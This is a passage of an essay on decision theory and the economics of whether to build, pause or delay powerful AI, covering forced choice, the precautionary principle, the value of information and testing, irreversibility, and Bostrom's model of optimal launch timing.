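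Here are the totals for some invented weights, with E = 6 and E′ = 2 throughout:

| Case | F | F′ | N | Believe | Believe denial | Withhold | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Choice, High Stakes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 46 | 42 | 40 | Neither |
| NASA Engineering | 20 | 20 | 1 | 27 | 23 | 40 | A only |
| Game Show | 20 | 5 | 20 | 31 | 42 | 25 | B only |

### Which case is powerful AI like?

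The decision about AI differs from all of these because waiting is, for the time being, the same as choosing not to build. Engineers can wait without choosing either alloy, and a driver can wait without taking either branch, but a developer who waits is already refraining from building. Whether her choice is forced therefore depends on how bad a period of not building would be, compared with building a system that turns out to be unsafe.

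Her position usually seems closer to the engineers'. A year's delay means losing a year of benefits and facing a year of background risk, while building an unsafe system could mean losing everything. The comparison makes delay look slightly better than it is, because the engineers lose almost nothing by waiting.

The choice becomes more like the one between the bank branches if a short delay would do permanent damage on the scale of a catastrophe. For instance, a much less careful rival might be a few months from finishing and certain to keep its lead. An objector would need evidence about that particular rival and its progress to show this. Enormous stakes alone do not make the choice forced, since the engineers face them too. Even in a real race, the developer's choice might be more like the one in the game show than the one between the bank branches, because a decision to refrain, unlike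 extinction, can sometimes be reversed.

The comparison with the engineers raises a problem for the demand for evidence. If wrongly believing that a system is safe would lead to extinction, condition A might hold however good the evidence gets. Hernandez and Laskowski (2021) make this objection to Schroeder's view in *Practical reasons for belief without stakes*, using another bank story. Hannah sees a sign on the bank that reads "Open Seven Days a Week". If she fails to deposit her check in time, she will lose her house and go to prison, and the mafia will break her kneecaps. Hernandez and Laskowski think she still knows that the bank will be open, but Schroeder's view seems to imply that she doesn't.

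They suggest that the point of withholding judgment is to keep an inquiry open, so a person has less reason to withhold it when better evidence is unlikely to turn up. That seems right about Hannah, who already has excellent evidence, but it doesn't extend to weak evidence. Nobody is ever likely to learn whether the number of stars in the galaxy is odd or even, but that is no reason to believe either answer. Likewise, a developer who has run out of safety tests may have no way to learn more and still not be justified in believing that her system is safe.

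Philosophers also disagree about whether and how stakes affect belief. Schmidt (2023), in *Reasons, attenuators, and virtue*, compares Schroeder's view that high stakes are reasons against believing with the view that they raise the threshold for justified belief. Schmidt prefers the view that they weaken the reasons that evidence provides. All three views imply that when the bill is due, Hannah should not believe the bank will be open. Jane's case suggests that step 3 of the argument for paralysis hardly relies on stakes, since she has to withhold belief even if nothing depends on whether John comes to the party.

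### Acting without believing

*The Epistemic Consequences of Forced Choice* (Schroeder 2017) describes a dilemma that the philosopher Andy Mueller raised in 2017 against Schroeder's treatment of forced choice. If Hannah does not know which branch is open, as Mueller's own intuition suggests, then practical considerations must be preventing her from knowing, and Mueller thinks Schroeder's model cannot explain how. If she does know, she knows partly because of what she would lose by not making up her mind. But avoiding that loss is just the benefit of making up her mind, and Mueller thinks such benefits have no more to do with knowledge than the rewards in Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because of what believers stand to gain.

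Schroeder replied that he could accept Mueller's intuition by giving N less weight. He also said he had never meant N to include every benefit of having a belief. It would include the disadvantage of having no belief to act on, but not a cash prize for making up one's mind. Mueller has continued to use forced choice against rival accounts of how stakes affect knowledge, including in *Assessing Potential Explanations of Pragmatic Encroachment* (Mueller 2021).

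Schroeder abandoned N anyway, because he had found a different flaw in his model. Suppose Hannah's evidence for each branch has a weight of 2. With the other weights unchanged, each belief gets 42 and withholding gets 40. Under the model, she could believe in either branch but could not withhold, even though she has no more reason to believe in one than the other. Brunero points out that strengthening the reasons to withhold would not solve this, because they would have to grow whenever the evidence on both sides grew, and the model doesn't explain why they would.

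In the revised model, each belief has to pass its own test. Believing a claim is rational only if E ≥ E′ + F, and believing its denial is rational only if E′ ≥ E + F′. Adding these together gives 0 ≥ F + F′, which is impossible if either error does any harm, so the two beliefs can't both be rational. If neither passes its test, the person should withhold judgment.

The revision also removes an odd consequence for AI. In the original model, the harm from wrongly believing that a system is safe was a reason to believe that it is unsafe. If false alarms did little harm, a big enough potential catastrophe could make it rational to believe, on almost no evidence, that a system is dangerous. In the revised model, the harm from wrongly believing that a system is safe counts only against that belief.

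The revised model omits N. Schroeder now thinks there are no proper reasons against withholding belief, or only very weak ones, because "forced action does not require belief". Hannah can withhold belief and still be more confident that the Chapala Street branch is open than that the other one is, which is enough for her to drive there.

In *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, Schroeder (2017) explains why credences can guide action even when the stakes are very high. Sam is riding a Ferris wheel and has a credence of 0.98 that her seatbelt would hold if she leaned out. If it failed, she would fall four feet at the bottom and to her death at the top. She can reasonably lean out at the bottom and refuse to at the top without changing her credence, because an expected value calculation already includes how bad each fall would be. If she also became less confident in the seatbelt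 as she went up, she would be counting the height twice.

If she instead let a belief that comes and goes with the stakes guide her, she could lose money. At the top, where she withholds belief, she would pay 2 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the belt would fail. At the bottom, where she believes the belt would hold, she might pay 99 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it would hold. She would then have spent $1.01 on two bets that are certain to return $1 in total.

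A developer can act on her credence in the same way. If she is 70% sure that a system is safe, she should believe neither that it is safe nor that it is unsafe, but she can still find her best option by comparing her credence with the bar for building. If that option is to build, she should not tell the public that the system is safe, because she is not in a position to believe it.

### Rules that forbid every option

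A rule can also cause paralysis by forbidding every option, whatever anyone believes. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the precautionary principle does this. That form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein objects that regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids both, along with everything in between, and "leads in no direction at all".

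Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on something better, and they often assume that nature is benign and that the danger comes from new technology. An objector could say much the same about people who worry about AI and pay little attention to the diseases it might cure.

Sunstein's charge does not apply to weaker forms of the principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply a similar idea to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI and that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments could do a lot to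 meet that obligation without banning powerful AI. Much of the research and precaution that Chappell calls for is also possible without a ban. Nor does Sunstein's charge apply to a developer who compares her credence with the bar, because her calculation includes the risks of both options.

The Statement on Superintelligence is more vulnerable to this objection because it would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that doing so will be safe. By the same standard, the prohibition would need broad scientific consensus that the world could safely go without superintelligence, and no such consensus exists. The signatories can reply that they made a demand about one technology and never endorsed a general principle, but they still need a reason to apply the standard to developers and not to their own proposal.

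Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* offers a way to test such a reason. On his account, a version of the principle has to specify how much evidence of harm is enough, how bad the harm must be and what precaution to take. It also has to be consistent, meaning that the same standards of evidence and harm must not rule out the precaution it recommends. If they do, its defenders have to change the standards or the precaution.

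One version that Steel favours would phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Building powerful AI meets that condition. A permanent ban may meet it too, since a pandemic could plausibly become catastrophic without the AI that would have stopped it. The rule would then count against the ban. It might also count against a two-year pause, because such a pandemic could strike in that time.

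A stricter standard of evidence can forbid some of these options and allow others. Suppose the rule forbids anything with at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance (these figures are invented) is 5% for building now, 3% for a permanent ban and 0.2% for a two-year pause. The rule then forbids building now and the permanent ban, but allows the pause. Its defenders avoid paralysis, but only by estimating the dangers of not building, which is what the objector wanted them to do.

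*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) describes the precautionary principle, very roughly, as the rule that decision makers should in some circumstances concentrate on avoiding catastrophe, even if they have to give up substantial benefits. Under such a rule, forgone benefits may not count against a precaution at all, so an objector who mentions only the wealth that AI would have created has not shown that a ban breaks the rule behind it. Delayed defences and less careful builders are more of a problem for the ban, since either could end in the kind of catastrophe the rule is supposed to prevent.

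## When is it better to wait and learn more?

The bars for building and refraining add to 1 only if there is no third option. If a developer can also wait for a safety test, both bars can rise. Waiting is worthwhile if the developer might learn something that would change her decision, and if she can still build afterwards. Opponents of a pause dispute both conditions. Some think people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it, and others think a pause would never end.

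### Adding a test

Suppose building gains 100 if a system is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe, while refraining gives 0. With only those two options, building has the higher expected value if the system is more than 50% likely to be safe, and refraining does if it is less than 50% likely. Now add a test that passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. The test takes time, which reduces the gain from a safe system to 95. Building an unsafe system that passes still loses 100. A developer who waits for the result builds if the system passes and refrains if it fails.

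If p is her credence that the system is safe, the expected values are:

- Build now: 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100
- Refrain: 0
- Wait: 0.9p × 95 − 0.2(1 − p) × 100 = 105.5p − 20

Waiting is better than refraining when p is above 20 / 105.5, or about 0.19. It is better than building now when p is below 80 / 94.5, or about 0.85.

| Credence that the system is safe | Build now | Refrain | Wait and follow the test |
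|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −80 | 0 | −9.45 |
| 0.3 | −40 | 0 | 11.65 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 32.75 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0 | 53.85 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 74.95 |

She should build now only if she is at least 85% sure that the system is safe, and refrain for good only if she is at least 81% sure that it is unsafe. Both choices therefore need strong evidence, as steps 3 and 6 of the objection say. But it is the option to wait and learn more, rather than the size of the stakes, that raises both thresholds, because waiting is better than either choice unless she is already fairly sure.

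The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from gathering more evidence first. At a credence of 0.5, it is 32.75 here after subtracting the loss from delay. A pass would raise her credence to about 0.82 and a failure would lower it to about 0.11, so the result would determine whether she should build. At a credence of 0.1 or 0.9, the test is not worth waiting for because neither result would change her decision. A pass would raise a credence of 0.1 only to 0.33, which is too low to justify building, and a failure would lower a credence of 0.9 only to 0.53, which is still just high enough.

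If waiting reduces the gain to 70 instead of 95, it is the best option only between about 0.24 and 0.68. The bar for building falls from 85% to 68%, while the bar for refraining falls only from 81% to 76%. So an objector who shows that delay greatly reduces the gain mainly strengthens the case for building. A worse test also narrows the range. If the gain after waiting is 95, as before, but the test passes half of all unsafe systems, waiting is best between about 0.37 and 0.78. If the test passes 90% of unsafe systems as well as 90% of safe ones, she learns nothing from the result and waiting is never best.

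Multiplying all the payoffs by ten, including the gain after waiting, does not change the range, but it makes the test worth ten times as much, or 327.5 at a credence of 0.5. Suppose running the test also costs a fixed 50 for staff and computing power. With the original payoffs, that is more than the test is worth at any credence. With the larger payoffs, she should pay for it whenever her credence is between about 0.24 and 0.79.

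As with the drug trials, large stakes on both sides are a good reason to collect more evidence but a weaker reason to delay longer, because the benefits lost during the wait grow with the stakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of safety testing measures that loss in years of life.

Waiting can also make a system safer. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists three abilities that safe AI development depends on: making more capable systems safe, telling how risky they are, and holding back when necessary. The test covers only the second. Suppose researchers can also repair a quarter of unsafe systems during the wait, before the test. The bar for building immediately then rises slightly, to 88%. Waiting also becomes better than refraining at every credence, even for a developer who is certain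 the present system is unsafe. The prospect of repairs is therefore a reason to oppose a permanent ban as well as a reason not to build immediately.

### Decisions that cannot be reversed

A test that would have shown a system to be catastrophic is no use to a developer who has already built it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A planner who leaves a wild valley alone can still dam it in ten years, but once she has flooded it she cannot get it back. If she compares the expected benefits of the dam with those of the valley as if she had to decide once and for all, she will be too willing to build. Claude Henry reached a similar result, also in 1974.

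She would overlook what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since it also exists when the planner simply maximises expected value.

In the AI example, at a credence of 0.6, building now is worth 20. Waiting without running the test, then building anyway, is worth 0.6 × 95 − 0.4 × 100 = 17, so a developer who expects to learn nothing should build now. Waiting and acting on the test result is worth 43.3. The quasi-option value of waiting is therefore 43.3 − 17 = 26.3, far more than the 3 she loses through delay.

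This gives people who favour caution a reply even when L, the possible loss from building, equals G, the possible gain. Nobody can reverse extinction, but a developer who holds off this year can build next year. The permanence of extinction is already part of L, so they should not count it again. The additional reason for caution is that waiting lets people use what they learn.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

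Economists have applied this reasoning to AI, with conflicting results. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may be coming. If so, it strikes at a random time and does damage in every sector that has switched, in proportion to how capable the new technology has become. Some of those sectors cannot switch back.

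Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40. They also assume that, in a disaster, half of the sectors that had switched would be unable to switch back, and that yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's initial output.

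The best plan is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then expand as the danger falls. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8% a year.

Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A faster-improving technology would do more damage in a disaster. Also, when growth is almost as fast as the rate at which people discount the future, most of the benefit lies far ahead, so a short delay loses little of it. But when the possible damage is small compared with the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more quickly.

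This is a problem for the argument that the more AI could do for people, the less they should delay building it. If AI's capacity for harm grows along with its capacity for good, more capable AI can justify a longer wait.

Still, 40 or 60 years is not a sensible estimate of how long to wait for powerful AI. Acemoglu and Lensman chose modest growth rates and measured harm in lost output, which is a poor measure of extinction's harm. Their model has a single household that lives forever, so nobody dies while waiting for a cure. People in the model also learn at the same speed whether all sectors use the technology or none do. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption, but they concede that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risk.

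Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if people can discover harms only by using AI. In the two-period model, using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit b in each period, and if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it.

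Suppose b = 1, d = 3, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If people could learn nothing, they should adopt AI only if the probability that it is harmful is below one in three. Now suppose they can find out whether AI is harmful by using it, and can stop if it is. At a probability of 0.4, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 60% chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period. That chance is worth 0.54 today, which is more than the expected loss, so people should try it.

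In general, they should adopt when the probability of harm, μ, is at most (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where δ is the weight of the second period. Here that limit is about 49%. The plus sign in the denominator follows from the expression for expected welfare in Gans's January 2024 draft, although the draft's formula has a minus sign, which would put the limit at about 90%.

If people cannot stop using AI once they have adopted it, what they learn helps only the parts of the economy that have not yet adopted it. If the whole economy adopted AI at once, people would learn too late to act on it, so it is often best to start with part of the economy. With the same numbers, expected welfare is highest when about 59% of the economy adopts AI at first if the probability of harm is 30%, and about 46% if it is 35%. Without learning, the best choice would be to adopt AI everywhere at 30% and nowhere at 35%.

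Gans summarises how the chance to learn changes early adoption. An optimist here expects AI to do more good than harm on current evidence, and a pessimist does not.

| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

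*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal *Economic Policy*, reports that there is "no reason to delay" when people can assess harms only in the real world. That is true only when adoption is reversible. Otherwise, optimists should still slow down.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which people can observe and then respond to. After extinction, nobody would be left to use the lesson. The argument for learning by use therefore supports releasing weaker systems, whose failures people would survive, more than it supports building powerful AI. How much people would learn about powerful AI this way depends on whether it would fail in the same ways as weaker systems. Gans has a similar worry about lab findings, which are useful only if the technology behaves the same way outside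 the lab.

Learning by use can also be slow. A column by Gans in Business & Finance gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and Freon. Leaded petrol caused lead poisoning, and Freon released chemicals that depleted the ozone layer. Governments banned both only after decades of use.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how fast to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back down. The firm is keener on the technology than society is, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't. They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows by then, and the firm may stay below the cap.

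This works because the regulator has little reason to worry when the firm moves more slowly. If a firm that is too keen on a technology still holds back, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something important soon, and society benefits from its restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across all the ways the firm might learn and all the degrees of excessive keenness they consider. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only policy with the best worst case that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

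A pause is a temporary speed limit of zero on scaling. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator would lift it once the evidence was good enough. But the model assumes that a firm that waits this year can still scale up next year, and some opponents of a pause do not believe this is true of AI.

### Can a pause be undone?

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, says in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace 2026) that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. She also thinks that if people stopped AI development, there is little risk they would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because they are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so great. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She admits that she may be missing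 something.

Grace's first claim depends partly on her second. If too much regulation only delays powerful AI, it may well be a much smaller error than allowing a catastrophe. If it permanently prevents powerful AI, we could lose most of the good that AI would have done, and Grace would need a separate argument for calling the error "minuscule".

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a post on the forum LessWrong later that month, argues that a pause would probably be very hard to reverse. According to the post, only two forces drive AI progress: Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period in which funding dries up. Only Moore's law would then be left. The post describes never developing superintelligence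 as worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

The three-option example shows how much this matters. Let r be the chance that the pause becomes permanent, in which case the result is 0, the same as refraining. Waiting is then worth (1 − r)(105.5p − 20). As long as r is below 1, waiting is still better than refraining when p is above 0.19, because a failed pause is no worse than never building. But the bar for building now falls as r rises:

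| Chance that the pause becomes permanent | Bar for building now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 100% | 50% |

A developer who is 60% sure that her system is safe should wait even if there is a 50% chance that the pause will become permanent. One who is 80% sure should wait only if that chance is below about 7%. The risk of a permanent pause is therefore a strong argument mainly for people who already think that AI is probably safe.

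wolajacy's reasoning about investment also supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If Moore's law continued through an AI winter, training a given system would get cheaper every year, and fewer investors would have to be persuaded to fund it. AI has already been through winters in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and funding came back both times.

Biology has a well-known example of a temporary pause in research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. Berg's group feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape. Scientists seem to have complied widely. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with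 precautions matched to its likely danger, but that a few kinds of experiment should still wait.

The field recovered quickly. The US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as further research proved reassuring. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that it had used bacteria to make human insulin, and American regulators approved the product in 1982.

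This partly supports Grace. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered a small part of molecular biology. Its organisers had called for a meeting from the start to decide what should happen next. Scientists kept their jobs and public grants, and hardly any industry yet depended on the technique, so the episode provides little evidence about whether private investors would return after a pause in AI.

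The history of nuclear power in the United States is closer to what wolajacy fears. American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, including every one they ordered after 1973, and they placed no new orders for about three decades after 1978. The decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and construction costs were rising, partly because safety rules kept changing.

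Restarting reactor construction was hard. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget, partly because few American firms and workers had recent experience building reactors. In South Carolina, the owners of two similar reactors abandoned them half-built in 2017. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster, and has not produced nuclear power since.

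These cases suggest that Grace is a little too confident. A country can neglect a useful technology for decades without anyone deciding to give it up for good. But humanity as a whole never stopped using nuclear power. Existing American reactors kept supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity, France built most of its reactors while American orders were declining, and China later built dozens. Powerful AI would probably return in the same way unless a pause covered every country able to build it. Competition from rivals makes a pause hard to maintain, which also makes a permanent one less likely.

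Nuclear power also had close substitutes. A utility that gave up on a reactor could sell the same electricity by burning coal or gas, even though the air pollution killed people. If powerful AI could do things that nothing else can, companies and governments would have more reason to return to it. An objector can't easily claim both that the benefits would be enormous and that everyone would lose interest in them. Public opposition is a more plausible obstacle, as it was for nuclear power in Italy.

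Some supporters of a pause might not want it to end. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) groups several plans for a global pause under the name Plan A. The pause would ideally last for decades, and people would use it either to prepare for superintelligence, for example through safety research, or to "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Grace's reassurance doesn't apply to a fortified pause, because its supporters would be trying to prevent a restart. They would have to defend never building powerful AI and could not appeal to the value of keeping the option open.

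Other plans include ways of restarting. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single company that would resume training if its example did not lead others to pause. Staff would move to safety research and products instead of losing their jobs, which would preserve the skills and some of the income that the American nuclear industry lost. Irving acknowledges that companies would find it hard to agree to conditional pauses, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others were doing. A company deciding whether to resume would have the same difficulty. Setting a date for that decision, like the one Berg's group planned for, would at least stop the company from delaying it indefinitely.

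## How much is lost if powerful AI comes late or never?

Even during a pause that ends on schedule, people die waiting for treatments that powerful AI might have provided. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case for taking this loss seriously. His earlier work did a lot to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction. He now points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building powerful AI to heart surgery that may kill a patient who would otherwise die of heart disease.

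The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now. An impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, gives a very different answer.

### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching powerful AI immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that powerful AI, if safe, will lead to treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who faced that chance indefinitely would live about another 1,400 years on average.

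Let x be the transition risk, the one-time chance that launching powerful AI causes a catastrophe, which in this model kills everyone at once. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Here L is the 40 years each person loses if the system is unsafe, and G is the 1,360 years each person gains if it is safe. The bar for building is L / (L + G) = 40 / 1,400, or about 3%. By this reckoning, a developer should launch her system even if she thinks it has a 95% chance of killing everyone, because the remaining 5% chance that it is safe is above the bar.

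The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If powerful AI added only 20 years, G would be 20, the bar would rise to 67%, and the highest risk worth taking would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, that risk would rise to 67%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because AI might also prevent accidents and suicides, but he told one reader that he chose it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point.

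### Now or later

Most proposals are to delay powerful AI, which would lose far less than never building it. Bostrom's timing model assumes that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year until the launch, which gives an average of 40 years left. About 2.5% of people would therefore die during a one-year delay, each losing the 1,400 more years they could have had.

The second column below shows what a delay loses, based on his figures, if the system is certain to be safe. The third shows how low the risk of killing everyone would have to fall to make the delay worthwhile, assuming that launching today carries a 20% risk.

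| Delay | Expected years lost per person if the system is safe | Risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34 | 18.0% |
| 5 years | 160 | 9.7% |
| 10 years | 301 | Not worthwhile even at 0% |
| Forever | 1,360 | Not worthwhile |

Delaying powerful AI by a year loses about one fortieth as much as never building it, and is much easier to justify. Someone who wants never to build it has to show that the risk is above 97%, but someone who wants to wait a year only has to show that a year of safety work would reduce the risk from 20% to 18%. An objector who cites the loss from never building it against a proposal to wait a year overstates the loss by a factor of about 40.

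To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk today is p₀ and r is the rate at which it declines, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). With m₀ as the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ as the rate after it (1/1,400), each person can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

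The first part is the time a person lives before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). At that point, another year of waiting would save about as many people from a bad launch as it would leave to die of other causes.

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%. A world that starts at 20% gets there in 8 months, and a world that starts at 50% takes over 9 years. Here are some of the best delays for other cases:

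| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

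(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found the error by recalculating the results, and the formula above confirms the correction.)

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because people gain little by waiting, and so does very fast progress because they do not need to wait long. The longest delays come when the risk is very high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily.

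These delays are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people die in the first few years. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model's figure is 2.5%, because it applies the same death rate to children and 90-year-olds. With a death rate of 0.75%, a year's delay loses about 10 years of life per person instead of 34. At 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, Bostrom's formula then gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true best delay would be a little shorter, since people alive today will become more likely to die as they age. But a correction based on Bostrom's own count of daily deaths turns a short pause into a long one, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Bostrom also advises readers not to fixate on them.

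### Discounting, diminishing returns and tests

Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years of life that are further away, so he discounts future years at 3% a year. Life after a successful launch may be better, so he counts each of those years as worth two of today's. And most people would turn down a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, so he assumes each additional year is worth a bit less than the one before. At the rate he uses, a life twice as long is about 1.67 times as valuable.

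Each row below adds an assumption to the row above it. The delays are Bostrom's figures for the case where safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. The last column follows from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Best delay at 20% risk | At 50% | At 80% | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
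| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| Life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| Diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

Discounting future years has fairly little effect on the delays but a large effect on the choice between now and never. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already have are worth 18. The 97% limit therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. Someone who discounts at an ordinary rate and expects no improvement in the quality of life should refuse even a 50% risk if safety work is making no progress.

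Launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. Under all three assumptions, a world that starts at 50% risk should wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone. To meet Price's limit of one in 10 million, it would have to wait well over a century.

Bostrom's more elaborate model assumes that safety work goes fastest just after powerful AI is first built, since researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for another five years and 2% after that. The best pause before launching is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

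If people can also choose how quickly to reach powerful AI, they should often hurry there and then pause before launching it, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if powerful AI would normally be five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to reach it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

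The advice relies on assumed rates of progress and on developers being able to stop when they have a finished system and the most to gain from using it. Bostrom says that the leading company is only a few months ahead, which is less than the 1.3 years it would need for the pause. A developer who hurries to build the system and then cannot pause will have given up safety research time for nothing.

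He also adds safety tests like the one in the three-option example. Decision makers start out considering risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress in the middle years, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because people can stop waiting once a system has passed a few tests. Testing raises expected value by about 3% in both scenarios. The tests add so little value partly because they are infrequent and cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

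People alive today would not all want the same launch date. With a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, the simple formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live, and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch.

### Objections from people alive today

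Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that under the model, launching immediately is sometimes best even when the risk is 95%. He is right, but this happens only when safety work achieves nothing, so that waiting has no benefit. With 3% discounting, never launching is best in the same case.

Häggström also objects, more fundamentally, that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live but mostly leaves out what else they want. Häggström cares about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families but thinks it roughly cancels out, because older people might want AI delayed for their grandchildren's sake while younger people might want it sooner for their parents'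 sake. Häggström points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive.

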